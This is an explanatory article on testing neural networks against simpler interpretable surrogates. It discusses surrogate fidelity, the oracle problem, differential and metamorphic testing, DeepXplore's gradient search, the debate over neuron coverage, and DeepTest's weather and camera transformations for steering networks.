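# Differential testing of neural networks and their interpretable surrogates under realistic input changes

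## What it means to test a network against a simpler surrogate

Differential testing is a way to find faults in software by giving two systems the same input and looking for different outputs, so the tester does not need to know the right output beforehand. Software engineers developed the method on programs such as compilers, and researchers later applied it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Testers can also use it more narrowly, to check whether a surrogate, which is a simplified model of a network, behaves like that network.

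Suppose a network names the animal in a photograph. Its developers cannot work out its reasons from its millions of parameters, so they fit a small decision tree to its outputs, using features that a person can name, such as ear shape and coat colour. On 10,000 photographs that were not used to train either model, the tree gives the same answer as the network 97% of the time. The developers then use the network on pictures from a wildlife camera, including some taken at dusk. The network still labels a fox as a fox, but the tree, which depends heavily on coat colour, labels it as a dog. Anyone who uses the tree to explain the network now has a wrong explanation, which they could not have predicted from the 97% agreement.

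The fox example is invented, but parts of it appear in published work. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, a tool that searches for images on which similar networks disagree, show a driving network that steers left on one road image and right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) is closer to the fox example. Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the paper's example, both networks label a handwritten digit as a 3 with similar, high confidence, but a small change to the image makes them disagree. A different change leaves both labels at 3 but drives the two confidences far apart, which comparing labels alone would miss. The researchers searched for these changes, so the example shows that such differences can occur, but not how often they occur in ordinary photographs.

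### What a surrogate is for, and how fidelity can mislead

People simplify a network to understand, at an abstract level, how it solves its task. They also hope to use that understanding to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations, including where it may fail, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. The surrogate may be a linear formula, a decision tree, a copy of the network with its internal representations reduced to a few dimensions, or, for a language model, a sparse replacement model. Any surrogate is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the original. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, in its tests, sparse replacement models became less faithful as the data shifted further.

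The usual measure of that is fidelity: how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier it can be the share of inputs that receive the same label from both. For a network that outputs a number, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses the statistic R²:

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's output on input x and g(x) is the surrogate's. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing the network's average output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an openly available language model can stand in for a closed one, adds two stricter levels of agreement: whether each part of the input has the same importance in both models, and whether the models share internal mechanisms. Fidelity without a qualifier means agreement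 of outputs, which a tester can measure without looking inside either model.

The definition includes the words "on a stated set of inputs" because a surrogate's fidelity on one set can be a poor guide to its fidelity on another. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict Californian house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. Fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 on homes from that same range but 0.289 on the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to strongly nonlinear behaviour of the network in that region. R² can also fall because its formula divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so the same absolute error produces a lower score where those outputs are close together.

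High average agreement can hide a failure on a small group of inputs. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 animal photographs are dark. Agreement of 97% allows 300 disagreements, so the tree could differ from the network on every dark photograph and still reach that score. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in networks from which many of the weights had been removed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but behaviour diverged considerably on a narrow subset of the images.

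A tester who suspects this can break the score down by lighting. That doesn't work in the second case, where the held-out photographs include no dark ones. Held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data and share its gaps, so the tester has to make or find the missing pictures. Training the surrogate on altered images does not always help either. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it almost perfectly on lightly altered training images. With a heavier combination of alterations, agreement was only 60%, even though the student had trained to match the teacher on those same images.

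High fidelity to the network also doesn't show that a surrogate predicts real outcomes accurately. On a set of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs it scored 0.67, below the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data. Among the highest-income homes in the Californian data, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, although its fidelity was no different there than in the middle range. Checking that a surrogate matches the network and checking that the network is correct therefore require different evidence.

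### The oracle problem and two ways round it

In software testing, an oracle is whatever a tester relies on to decide whether an output is wrong. It may be a written specification, a list of known answers or a person who looks at the result. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the "oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. For example, anyone can check that each step of a route proposed by a route-finding program is a real road, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as finding the route did.

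The problem is acute for neural networks. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, attribute this to training, which infers the rules from data and so leaves no complete specification to check the result against. A labelled test set acts as an oracle only for the examples in it. When a tester generates thousands of new inputs, somebody has to supply the correct answers, and for some tasks even experts struggle to do so. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware, where a security professional may be unable to tell whether a file is harmful without running it.

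Differential testing compares two systems on the same input, so the tester does not need to know the correct output. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. McKeeman's team generated test programs mechanically, ran each one through several compilers and examined the cases in which the results differed. Most tests produced no difference and needed no human attention, so the team could run millions of them. For two systems f₁ and f₂, the tester expects f₁(x) = f₂(x) and flags every disagreement input, meaning an x for which f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x).

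A flagged disagreement may not be a bug. McKeeman points out that the C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can differ and both be correct. Shared faults are harder to notice, because two systems with the same fault agree and raise no flag. Mughal and Bilal (2026) therefore hold, in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, that the comparison is stronger when the second system is more independent. A separately developed reference program gives the strongest evidence, and agreement among several versions written by one language model gives much weaker evidence.

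By that standard, a surrogate is a very weak oracle for its network. It is fitted to the network's outputs, mistakes included, so agreement between the two is hardly any evidence that the network is right. But testing a surrogate means checking how well it matches the network, so the network's output is the reference. If the network labels a fox as a dog and a surrogate tree labels it correctly, the tree has failed as a surrogate on that input. McKeeman foresaw this kind of use when he recommended differential testing to teams that must duplicate the behaviour of an existing program. In such work, comparing the two outputs is enough to decide whether each input passes, once the tester has chosen how large a difference counts as a failure.

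Metamorphic testing also works around the oracle problem, but it does so by comparing one system's outputs on two related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed building new tests from old ones that had appeared to succeed. In one of its examples, a program that looks up numbers in a sorted list finds 25 in the right position, but follow-up searches for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, expose a fault in how the program splits the list.

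A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a system's outputs on an input and on a changed version of it. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the sine function as a simple example. Few people know the sine of 0.7, but sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a program that returns 0.644 for 0.7 must return −0.644 for −0.7. Any other result reveals an error. The relation can still miss errors, because a program that simply returned its input would satisfy it. That program would violate a second relation, sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), by returning 0.7 for 0.7 and about 6.98 for 0.7 + 2π.

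For the animal classifier, the relation might be that a darker copy of a photograph should receive the same label. DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving networks, uses relations of this type for rain, fog and camera changes. Exact equality is too strict when the output is a number, so Zhang and colleagues, who altered the weather in road images, counted a change in the steering angle as an inconsistency only when it exceeded a set bound.

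The example of the fox at dusk calls for both changed inputs, as in metamorphic testing, and a comparison between two models, as in differential testing. Differential testing on the original photographs would show the tree and the network in agreement. A metamorphic test of the network would show no fault because the network's label stays the same, and a test of the tree alone would show that the tree is unstable but not whether the network is unstable in the same way. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) combines the two methods for networks whose parameters are stored at lower precision to save memory, and counts differing labels on transformed images. Doing the same with an interpretable surrogate is a proposal that builds on this work.

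### Realistic changes and label-preserving changes

A test of this kind begins with a seed input, an unaltered example such as a daylight photograph of a fox. The tester then chooses a transformation family, a kind of realistic change with adjustable parameters. One example is rotating the photograph by 0 to 30 degrees. Another is darkening it by multiplying the brightness of every pixel by a factor k, which ranges from 1 (no change) down to perhaps 0.3. The limits matter as much as the kind of change, since a k of 0.01 would make the photograph too dark for anyone to find the fox.

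A realistic input is one that could plausibly occur where the system is used. A label-preserving change is one that leaves the correct answer to the system's task unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because many familiar changes are both realistic and label-preserving. For example, darkening a photograph from noon to dusk is realistic for any outdoor camera, and it preserves the label when the task is to name the animal in the photograph. If the task is to sort photographs into day and night, the same darkening is still realistic, but it changes the correct answer.

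Whether a change preserves the label determines which tests a tester can run. The simplest metamorphic relation, "the output should stay the same", holds only for label-preserving changes. For other changes, the tester must know how the right answer moves, as with the change of sign in the sine example. Differential testing of a surrogate requires neither label preservation nor this knowledge. Both models receive the same darkened picture, and a difference between their outputs counts against the surrogate, whatever the correct label has become. Label preservation still helps afterwards in working out which model got the picture wrong.

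Limiting the search to realistic inputs makes its results more useful. A surrogate is simpler than its network, so the two will almost certainly disagree somewhere in the space of all possible images, most of which look like static. Finding such a disagreement does little to show whether the tree can be trusted on the wildlife camera. When McKeeman tested compilers, developers dismissed odd test cases by saying "Nobody would do that", and his team went on to generate programs that resembled real ones. Zhang and colleagues add that when a test image looks unrealistic, it is hard to tell whether the error lies in the network or in the test.

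The opposing view is that unrealistic inputs also reveal how a model works, because they can separate cues that always appear together in ordinary inputs. McKeeman's own results partly support this view. Strings of valid C words that formed no sensible program still exposed real faults, including a compiler crash on the constant 1E1000.

Realistic inputs matter most to someone who plans to rely on a surrogate in a known setting. Suppose a surrogate matches a network on held-out data, and we have a family of input changes that could occur in use. How can a tester find the changes that make the two models' outputs differ, and what can we then conclude about the surrogate?

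## DeepXplore: searching for images on which similar networks disagree

DeepXplore calculates which change to an image is likely to push the networks' outputs apart, which is a more direct way to find disagreements than altering images at random. It compares networks of equal standing, such as three image classifiers with similar accuracy, and none of them is a surrogate for another. A tester can also use the method on surrogates by rewriting its objective for a network and a simplified model. DeepXplore's results also show that a tester can learn little from the number of disagreements alone.

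### How the search works

The tester supplies several networks for the same task and a collection of seed inputs, which need no labels. The tester also needs access to the networks' parameters, because DeepXplore has to calculate how the outputs depend on each pixel. Pei and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. Take a seed image x that all the networks assign to the same class, c.
2. Pick one network at random. The search will try to change this network's answer while the others keep theirs.
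3. Pick a neuron that no test image has activated so far. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t.
4. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect a score, the joint objective, which is higher when the networks are closer to disagreeing and when the chosen neuron's output is larger.
5. Adjust the calculated values so that the change imitates a realistic effect, such as dimmer light, and alter the image by one step.
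6. Run all the networks on the new image. If the picked network now gives a different class from the others, save the image and go to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The search ends when the saved images have activated a target share of the neurons. The joint objective is:

J(x) = (sum of Fₖ(x)[c] over all networks k except j) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the original class c, j is the network that should deviate, and fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The weight λ₁ sets how strongly the search tries to lower network j's confidence in c, relative to keeping the other networks at their original answer. The weight λ₂ sets how strongly it tries to activate new neurons. Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1 for the main image experiments.

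DeepXplore illustrates the search with two networks that classify pictures as cars or faces, starting from a photograph of a red car. Suppose both networks give "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, and ignoring the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If a change to the image lowers the first network's probability to 0.85 and the second's to 0.3, the objective rises to 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55. The second network now labels the car as a face, so DeepXplore saves the image.

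The calculation in step 4 produces a gradient, a list with one number for each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Adding a multiple of the gradient to the image therefore tends to raise the objective, and repeating this is called gradient ascent. DeepXplore uses almost the same arithmetic as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the network's weights.

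### Rules for lighting and occlusion

Unrestricted gradient ascent would change each pixel by a different amount and could produce a pattern of specks that no camera would record. DeepXplore avoids this by altering the gradient before each step. For lighting changes, it averages the gradient over all pixels, then brightens every pixel by the same amount if the average is positive or darkens them all by the same amount if it is negative. For example, if a four-pixel image has the gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3), the average is 0.05, so all four pixels become brighter, even though darkening the second and fourth would have raised the objective.

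Two other rules imitate something in front of the lens. One confines all changes to a single small rectangle, which the search can place anywhere in the image. The other imitates specks of dirt by choosing several tiny patches and only letting their pixels darken.

Under the lighting rule, every pixel changes by the same amount at every step, so the total change to a seed is a single number, the shift in brightness. An ordinary 8-bit image stores whole pixel values from 0 to 255, so there are only 511 possible shifts, from −255 to 255, and a tester could try them all. Pei and colleagues do not draw this conclusion in the 2017 paper, but it follows from their rule.

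Clipping, which limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 255, creates an exception. Brightening a pixel at 250 by 10 levels gives 255, and darkening it by 10 levels then gives 245 instead of 250. A search that changes direction can therefore reach slightly flattened images that a sweep of single shifts would miss.

Pei and colleagues limit the total shift only by the pixel range, so a search can continue until the picture is entirely white or black. A nearly white road image is unrealistic, and the change does not preserve the label because the image no longer shows which way to steer. The tester therefore has to add a limit, such as 60 levels in either direction, which would also shorten the sweep to 121 shifts.

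Trying every shift takes longer than a search that stops at the first disagreement. Pei and colleagues report that one prediction and one gradient calculation take about 120 milliseconds per image on a large network, so 511 images would take about a minute. With suitable settings, their search found its first disagreement on such networks in one to two seconds. But a sweep that finds nothing shows that none of the shifts causes a disagreement, whereas gradient ascent cannot rule one out. In a later version of the paper, Pei and colleagues call this lack of a guarantee a key limitation of their search. They also point to follow-up work on kinds of change with few enough possible results for a tester to check them all.

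The same approach fails for the rectangle. The rule fixes the area that may change but not the pixel values inside it, so a 10 by 10 greyscale patch has 100 free values in addition to its position. A gradient is much more useful there, but Pei and colleagues note in the later version that it is hard to calculate for effects such as rain or snow.

### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of three image datasets. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, ImageNet contains photographs of everyday objects and animals, and the driving dataset pairs views through a windscreen with the human driver's steering-wheel angle. Each run started from 2,000 randomly chosen test images and used only the lighting rule.

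| Dataset | Network | Disagreement inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 1,073 |
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 1,968 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 827 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 1,969 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 1,976 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 1,996 |
| Driving | DAVE-orig | 1,720 |
| Driving | DAVE-norminit | 1,866 |
| Driving | DAVE-dropout | 1,930 |

The three MNIST networks each classify between 98.3% and 99% of the ordinary test images correctly, so they must agree on nearly all of them. Yet changing the brightness made them disagree on hundreds or thousands of images. On ImageNet, the search succeeded for almost every seed, if each seed supplied at most one saved image. Similar test scores are therefore weak evidence that two models will respond alike when the brightness changes.

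The counts do not show how often the networks would disagree in use. DeepXplore stops at the first disagreement it finds, so a seed counts the same whether the networks disagree after a shift of 10 levels or only when the picture is almost white. To judge the risk for a real camera, a tester would need to know how large the shift was when each disagreement began, and how often shifts of that size occur.

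Pei and colleagues call the saved images erroneous behaviours. That is reasonable when the change preserves the label, since two different classes cannot both be right, but the disagreement alone does not show which network is wrong. To label images for retraining, they used the networks' majority vote, a method that cannot settle a disagreement between one network and one surrogate. They added 100 such images to the MNIST training data and trained each network for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random images or adversarial images (images with a small change calculated to make a network fail).

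Disagreement inputs can also help to explain why two models differ. In another experiment, the researchers trained one copy of LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST data and another on a version in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They generated images that the first copy classified as a 9 and the second as a 1, then looked for the training images that most resembled them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The cause was simple and the researchers had planted it, so the result shows only that such tracing can work in a favourable case.

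### Nearly identical networks

A good surrogate should be close to its network, so it matters how well the search performs when two models hardly differ. Pei and colleagues tested this with LeNet-1, the smallest of their digit networks. They trained a reference version for 10 epochs on all 60,000 MNIST training images, then made variants that each changed either the number of training images, the number of filters (small pattern detectors applied across the image) in each convolutional layer, or the number of training epochs. For each pair of reference and variant, they ran DeepXplore on 100 seeds and recorded the average number of iterations before the first disagreement, with a limit of 1,000.

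| Difference in training images | Average iterations |
|---|---|
| 0 | none found within 1,000 |
| 1 | none found within 1,000 |
| 100 | 616.1 |
| 1,000 | 503.7 |
| 10,000 | 256.9 |

| Difference in filters per layer | Average iterations |
|---|---|
| 0 | none found within 1,000 |
| 1 | 69.6 |
| 2 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 18.7 |

| Difference in training epochs | Average iterations |
|---|---|
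| 0 | none found within 1,000 |
| 5 | 453.8 |
| 10 | 433.9 |
| 20 | 348.7 |
| 40 | 210 |

Within each table, the search takes longer as the networks become more alike. It reached the limit on the pairs with no difference, because identical networks can't disagree. Pei and colleagues therefore count only one real failure, the pair whose training sets differed by a single image. They conclude that DeepXplore is very good at finding differences even between networks with minute variations. The tables support this for networks that differed by one filter, where the search took about 70 iterations, but less clearly for networks whose training sets differed by 100 images, where it took more than 600.

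The objective helps explain the slowdown. With two networks and λ₁ = 1, its disagreement part is F₁(x)[c] − F₂(x)[c], the difference between their confidences in the original class. If the networks are nearly identical, this difference and its gradient are close to zero for every image. The gradient of the neuron term does not shrink in the same way, so it can determine the direction of each step. The lighting rule uses only the sign of the average gradient, so the search may brighten or darken the image for reasons that have little to do with disagreement.

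This is a problem for testing surrogates, because the search gives the least guidance when the surrogate is very faithful. If the search reaches the limit, the two models may agree under every change in the family, or the search may have missed a disagreement.

The near-copy experiment used only the lighting rule, so testing 511 shifts per seed would have shown whether any whole-number change in brightness made the two networks disagree, apart from the clipping exception. That is about half the iterations that the researchers allowed before giving up. Their listed step size of 10 would turn any image white or black after 26 steps in one direction. Searches that lasted hundreds of iterations must therefore have revisited brightness levels or used smaller steps than the paper lists.

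### Neuron coverage and the dispute over it

The neuron term in the objective comes from an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, whose code consists of a few general operations. Pei and colleagues found that 10 random images ran 100% of the code for every image network they tested. They proposed counting neurons instead:

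neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (total number of neurons)

The formula printed in the paper has "for all" test inputs where this one has "at least one". Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every input activates, so adding tests could never raise the score. Suppose a network has five neurons, one image activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, and another activates neurons 3 and 4. Together the images activate four of the five neurons, so coverage is 80%. The printed formula would give 20%, because neuron 3 is the only one that both images activate.

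Pei and colleagues plainly meant "at least one", since they use those words when describing their experiments. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) repeat the slip in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, where the formula again has "for all". *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a later testing tool, has the correct wording. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) avoids the problem by defining when a single test covers a neuron.

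The score also depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure means little without it. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured eight networks on sets of 100 unaltered images, after scaling the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0, 22.8% with a threshold of 0.2 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. This helps to explain why other findings seem to conflict. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that 10 random images never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of them, and concludes that the measure is too coarse.

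#### What the coverage term adds

Pei and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, so activating more neurons exercises more of the rules that a network has learned. As evidence, they compared pairs of digit images on LeNet-5. The network has 268 neurons, and each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 45.9. Which neurons activate therefore depends partly on the kind of input, but this does not show that faults are more common where neurons have stayed inactive.

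DeepXplore also ran the search on 2,000 MNIST seeds with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0), using a threshold of 0.25, and repeated the comparison three times.

| Run | Coverage without / with the term | Diversity without / with | Disagreements without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 | 871 / 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 | 789 / 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 | 734 / 658 |

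The coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and diversity by 7% to 30%, but it reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because many disagreements may be copies of one underlying fault. Their diversity measure does not establish that, because it adds up the pixel changes between each saved image and its seed rather than comparing the saved images with one another. Under the lighting rule, a higher score means a larger average shift in brightness, so the coverage term may simply have made the lighting less realistic.

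Another gap in the analogy with code is that neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together, a combination that ordinary tests rarely produce. A photograph of a face covers "nose" and a photograph of a red car covers "red", so both neurons count as covered even though no test has activated them together.

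#### The criticism from 2019 onwards

Coverage-based tools also search directly for inputs that make a network fail, and *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults they had found more to that search than to high coverage. DeepXplore's three comparisons give limited support to this explanation, since the search found more disagreements without the coverage term.

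Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the measure on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across a network's neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for eight networks that read digits, classify small photographs or steer cars. They checked whether the images in test sets with higher coverage fooled the network more often, looked more natural according to two automatic scores, and produced answers spread more evenly over the possible classes.

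For each of these qualities they calculated 64 correlations and looked for strong positive ones, of at least 0.7. They found two for fooling the network, one for natural appearance and three for even answers. Negative correlations were more common, with 33, 44 and 21 respectively. They trace the uneven answers to some classes activating more neurons than others, so that a search for coverage pushes images towards those classes. They also examined images that DeepXplore and DeepTest had generated. With no limit on brightness, many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

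These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets collected in other ways. The experiment combined a coverage term with a term for fooling the network, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% when that term was weighted most heavily. Some of that fall may come from dividing the search between two aims. The researchers say that they found a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and that they do not claim the measure is useless.

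Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found similar results in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, when they examined whether coverage helps to improve a network through retraining. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided tool, and their quality did not rise in step with coverage. The tool was also less effective than a standard adversarial method that ignores coverage.

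#### Replacements, and the measure's standing in 2025 and 2026

Critics have proposed at least two replacements for the measure. In *RobOT*, Wang and colleagues rank test images by loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Loss is high when a network gives the correct answer a low probability. They report that retraining on high-loss images made networks considerably more robust to adversarial changes. Unlike differential testing, ranking by loss requires a correct label for every image.

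Another replacement is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, both individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that it lacks a basic property of coverage, which is that adding tests never lowers the score. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

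This is a partial defence of the 2017 measure. Neuron coverage uses a threshold, so a neuron covered by one test stays covered. Adding tests therefore cannot lower the score, the order of the tests makes no difference, and the score has a fixed maximum of 100%. But Kim and colleagues do not claim that high coverage finds faults. They insist on treating coverage and fault detection separately, because a few extreme inputs may expose many faults while covering little of the network. They recommend judging any coverage measure by how well it responds to real faults, or to faults that researchers have planted in a network.

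Researchers still study coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still begins by comparing active neurons to lines of code. On the evidence so far, a high neuron coverage score shows that a set of tests activated many neurons, but it is not a reliable sign that few faults remain.

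For a surrogate under changing light, the tester can use a more direct measure, the share of allowed brightness shifts that the test has tried. This is a proposal, not a result from these papers. The measure works for a decision tree, which has no neurons to count. A tester who has tried all 121 shifts within a limit of 60 levels knows exactly which changes the comparison included for that seed.

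## DeepTest: rain, fog and camera changes in self-driving networks

DeepTest checks whether a network steers in about the same direction on a road image and on a changed copy of it, for example one with added rain. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), two of whom had also worked on DeepXplore, designed it so that a developer with only one driving network could test that network without a second one to compare it with.

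A tester can give DeepTest's changed images to both a network and its surrogate. The value of any disagreement depends on whether a car's camera could have recorded the image. Zhang and colleagues, who built DeepRoad, soon argued that many of DeepTest's images could not have been recorded this way.

### Nine changes to a road image

Tian and colleagues chose nine changes that imitate weather, lighting and camera movement, and sorted them into linear, affine and convolutional changes. The linear changes are brightness and contrast, which apply one formula to every pixel value p:

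brightness: p′ = p + β

contrast: p′ = α × p

With β = 40, pixel values of 20 and 100 become 60 and 140, so the gap between them stays at 80. With α = 1.4, they become 28 and 140, and the gap grows to 112.

The affine changes are translation, scaling, horizontal shearing and rotation. They move pixels to new positions and keep straight lines straight, as if the camera had shifted or tilted. Each change has a matrix with two rows and three columns, and multiplying it by a pixel's coordinates, written as (x, y, 1), gives the new position. For a rotation by an angle q, the rows are (cos q, −sin q, 0) and (sin q, cos q, 0), so:

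x′ = x cos q − y sin q

y′ = x sin q + y cos q

A rotation by 30 degrees moves the point (100, 50) to about (61.6, 93.3). In a translation, the third column of the matrix holds the distances to move.

The convolutional changes are blur, fog and rain, which mix each pixel with its neighbours. In the simplest blur, each pixel takes the average value of the 3 by 3 square around it. For fog and rain, the researchers combined several filters from Adobe Photoshop.

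| Change | Setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | β | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | α | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Translation | distance along both axes | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | factor along both axes | 1.5 to 6, in steps of 0.5 |
| Horizontal shear | shear factor | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | angle | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Blur | type and size of filter | ten settings of four filters |
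| Fog and rain | none listed | none listed |

These ranges leave out some ordinary conditions and include some odd ones. Every β is positive and every α is above 1, so no setting imitates dusk. With α = 3, every pixel above 85 reaches the maximum of 255, which erases the differences between those pixels. If the image keeps its size, a scale factor of 6 leaves only 1/36 of the original scene in view. DeepTest lists no strength for fog or rain, so a tester can find that a network fails in its fog but not at what thickness the failures begin.

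### Searching for useful pairs of changes

Seven of the changes have ten settings each, which makes 70 single changes and 4,900 ordered pairs for every seed. DeepTest does not try them all. It searches for pairs that raise neuron coverage, a measure with only a weak link to faults:

1. Put the seed images on a stack and take one off.
2. Choose a first change from those that have already worked on this image. If there are none, choose one at random. Pick its setting at random.
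3. Choose a second change and its setting at random, and apply both changes to the image.
4. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image activated, save it as a test, remember both changes and put the new image on the stack.
5. Otherwise, count a failed attempt and return to step 2. After a fixed number of failures, move on to the next image on the stack.

The search is greedy, so it keeps whatever immediately raises coverage. From 100 seed images, it made 254 tests that activated 88% of the neurons in the part of one network that processes images. By comparison, 7,000 images with one change each activated 75%.

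The search can also make images less realistic, because each saved image goes back on the stack for further changes. The limits in the table apply to each change separately, and the algorithm has no limit on the total, so two rotations of 30 degrees can add up to 60.

### From equal steering angles to a tolerance

The strictest metamorphic relation would be θₜ = θₒ, where θₒ is the steering angle for the original image and θₜ is the angle for the changed copy. A change from 5 degrees to 5.1 would violate it, so Tian and colleagues allowed a tolerance based on the errors the network makes on unaltered images.

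For each of n original images, they had the angle h that a human driver chose. The network's mean squared error is the average squared distance from those angles:

MSE_orig = (1/n) × sum of (hᵢ − θₒᵢ)²

A changed image passes if the network's squared error on it is at most λ times this average:

(hᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

A larger λ allows larger errors. DeepTest divides steering angles by 25 so that they fall between −1 and 1. On this scale, the Rambo network has an MSE of 0.05. With λ = 5, its squared error may reach 0.25, which corresponds to a steering error of 0.5, or 12.5 degrees.

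The strict rule compares two outputs of one network, whereas the relaxed rule, which adds a tolerance, compares one output with a human driver's angle. If Rambo steers at the same angle on a clear image and its foggy copy, and that angle is 15 degrees away from the human's, DeepTest reports an error even though the fog made no difference. A test of a surrogate would need to use the network's output as its reference instead of the human's angle.

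A less accurate network also gets a wider tolerance. Epoch, another of the tested networks, has an MSE of 0.10, so with λ = 5 it can be wrong by up to 17.7 degrees without this counting as an error. Error counts for different networks are therefore not directly comparable.

Even with a tolerance, some changes alter the correct answer. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the right steering angle depends on what the picture now shows. Tian and colleagues therefore added a second filter, which keeps a change at a given setting only if the network's average error on those images stays close to its average error on the originals:

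|MSE_changed − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

This filter cannot distinguish changes that alter the right answer from changes that the network handles badly. If a network steered wrongly on nearly every image with β = 100, the high average error would make the filter drop that setting, and DeepTest would report no errors for the setting on which the network did worst. The filter applies only to the seven simple changes, so it does not hide failures in fog or rain, or on images from the greedy search.

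### What DeepTest found

Udacity, an online teaching company, held a public competition to predict steering angles from camera images, and DeepTest tested three of the networks entered. Rambo, which came second, combines three networks that receive the differences between three consecutive frames. Chauffeur, which came third, also uses information from the previous 100 frames. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single network. The researchers trained it themselves because its developers had not published a trained copy.

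With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

The paper's text swaps the totals for rain and fog. The totals shown here come from its tables, and only these match the sums of the counts for the three networks.

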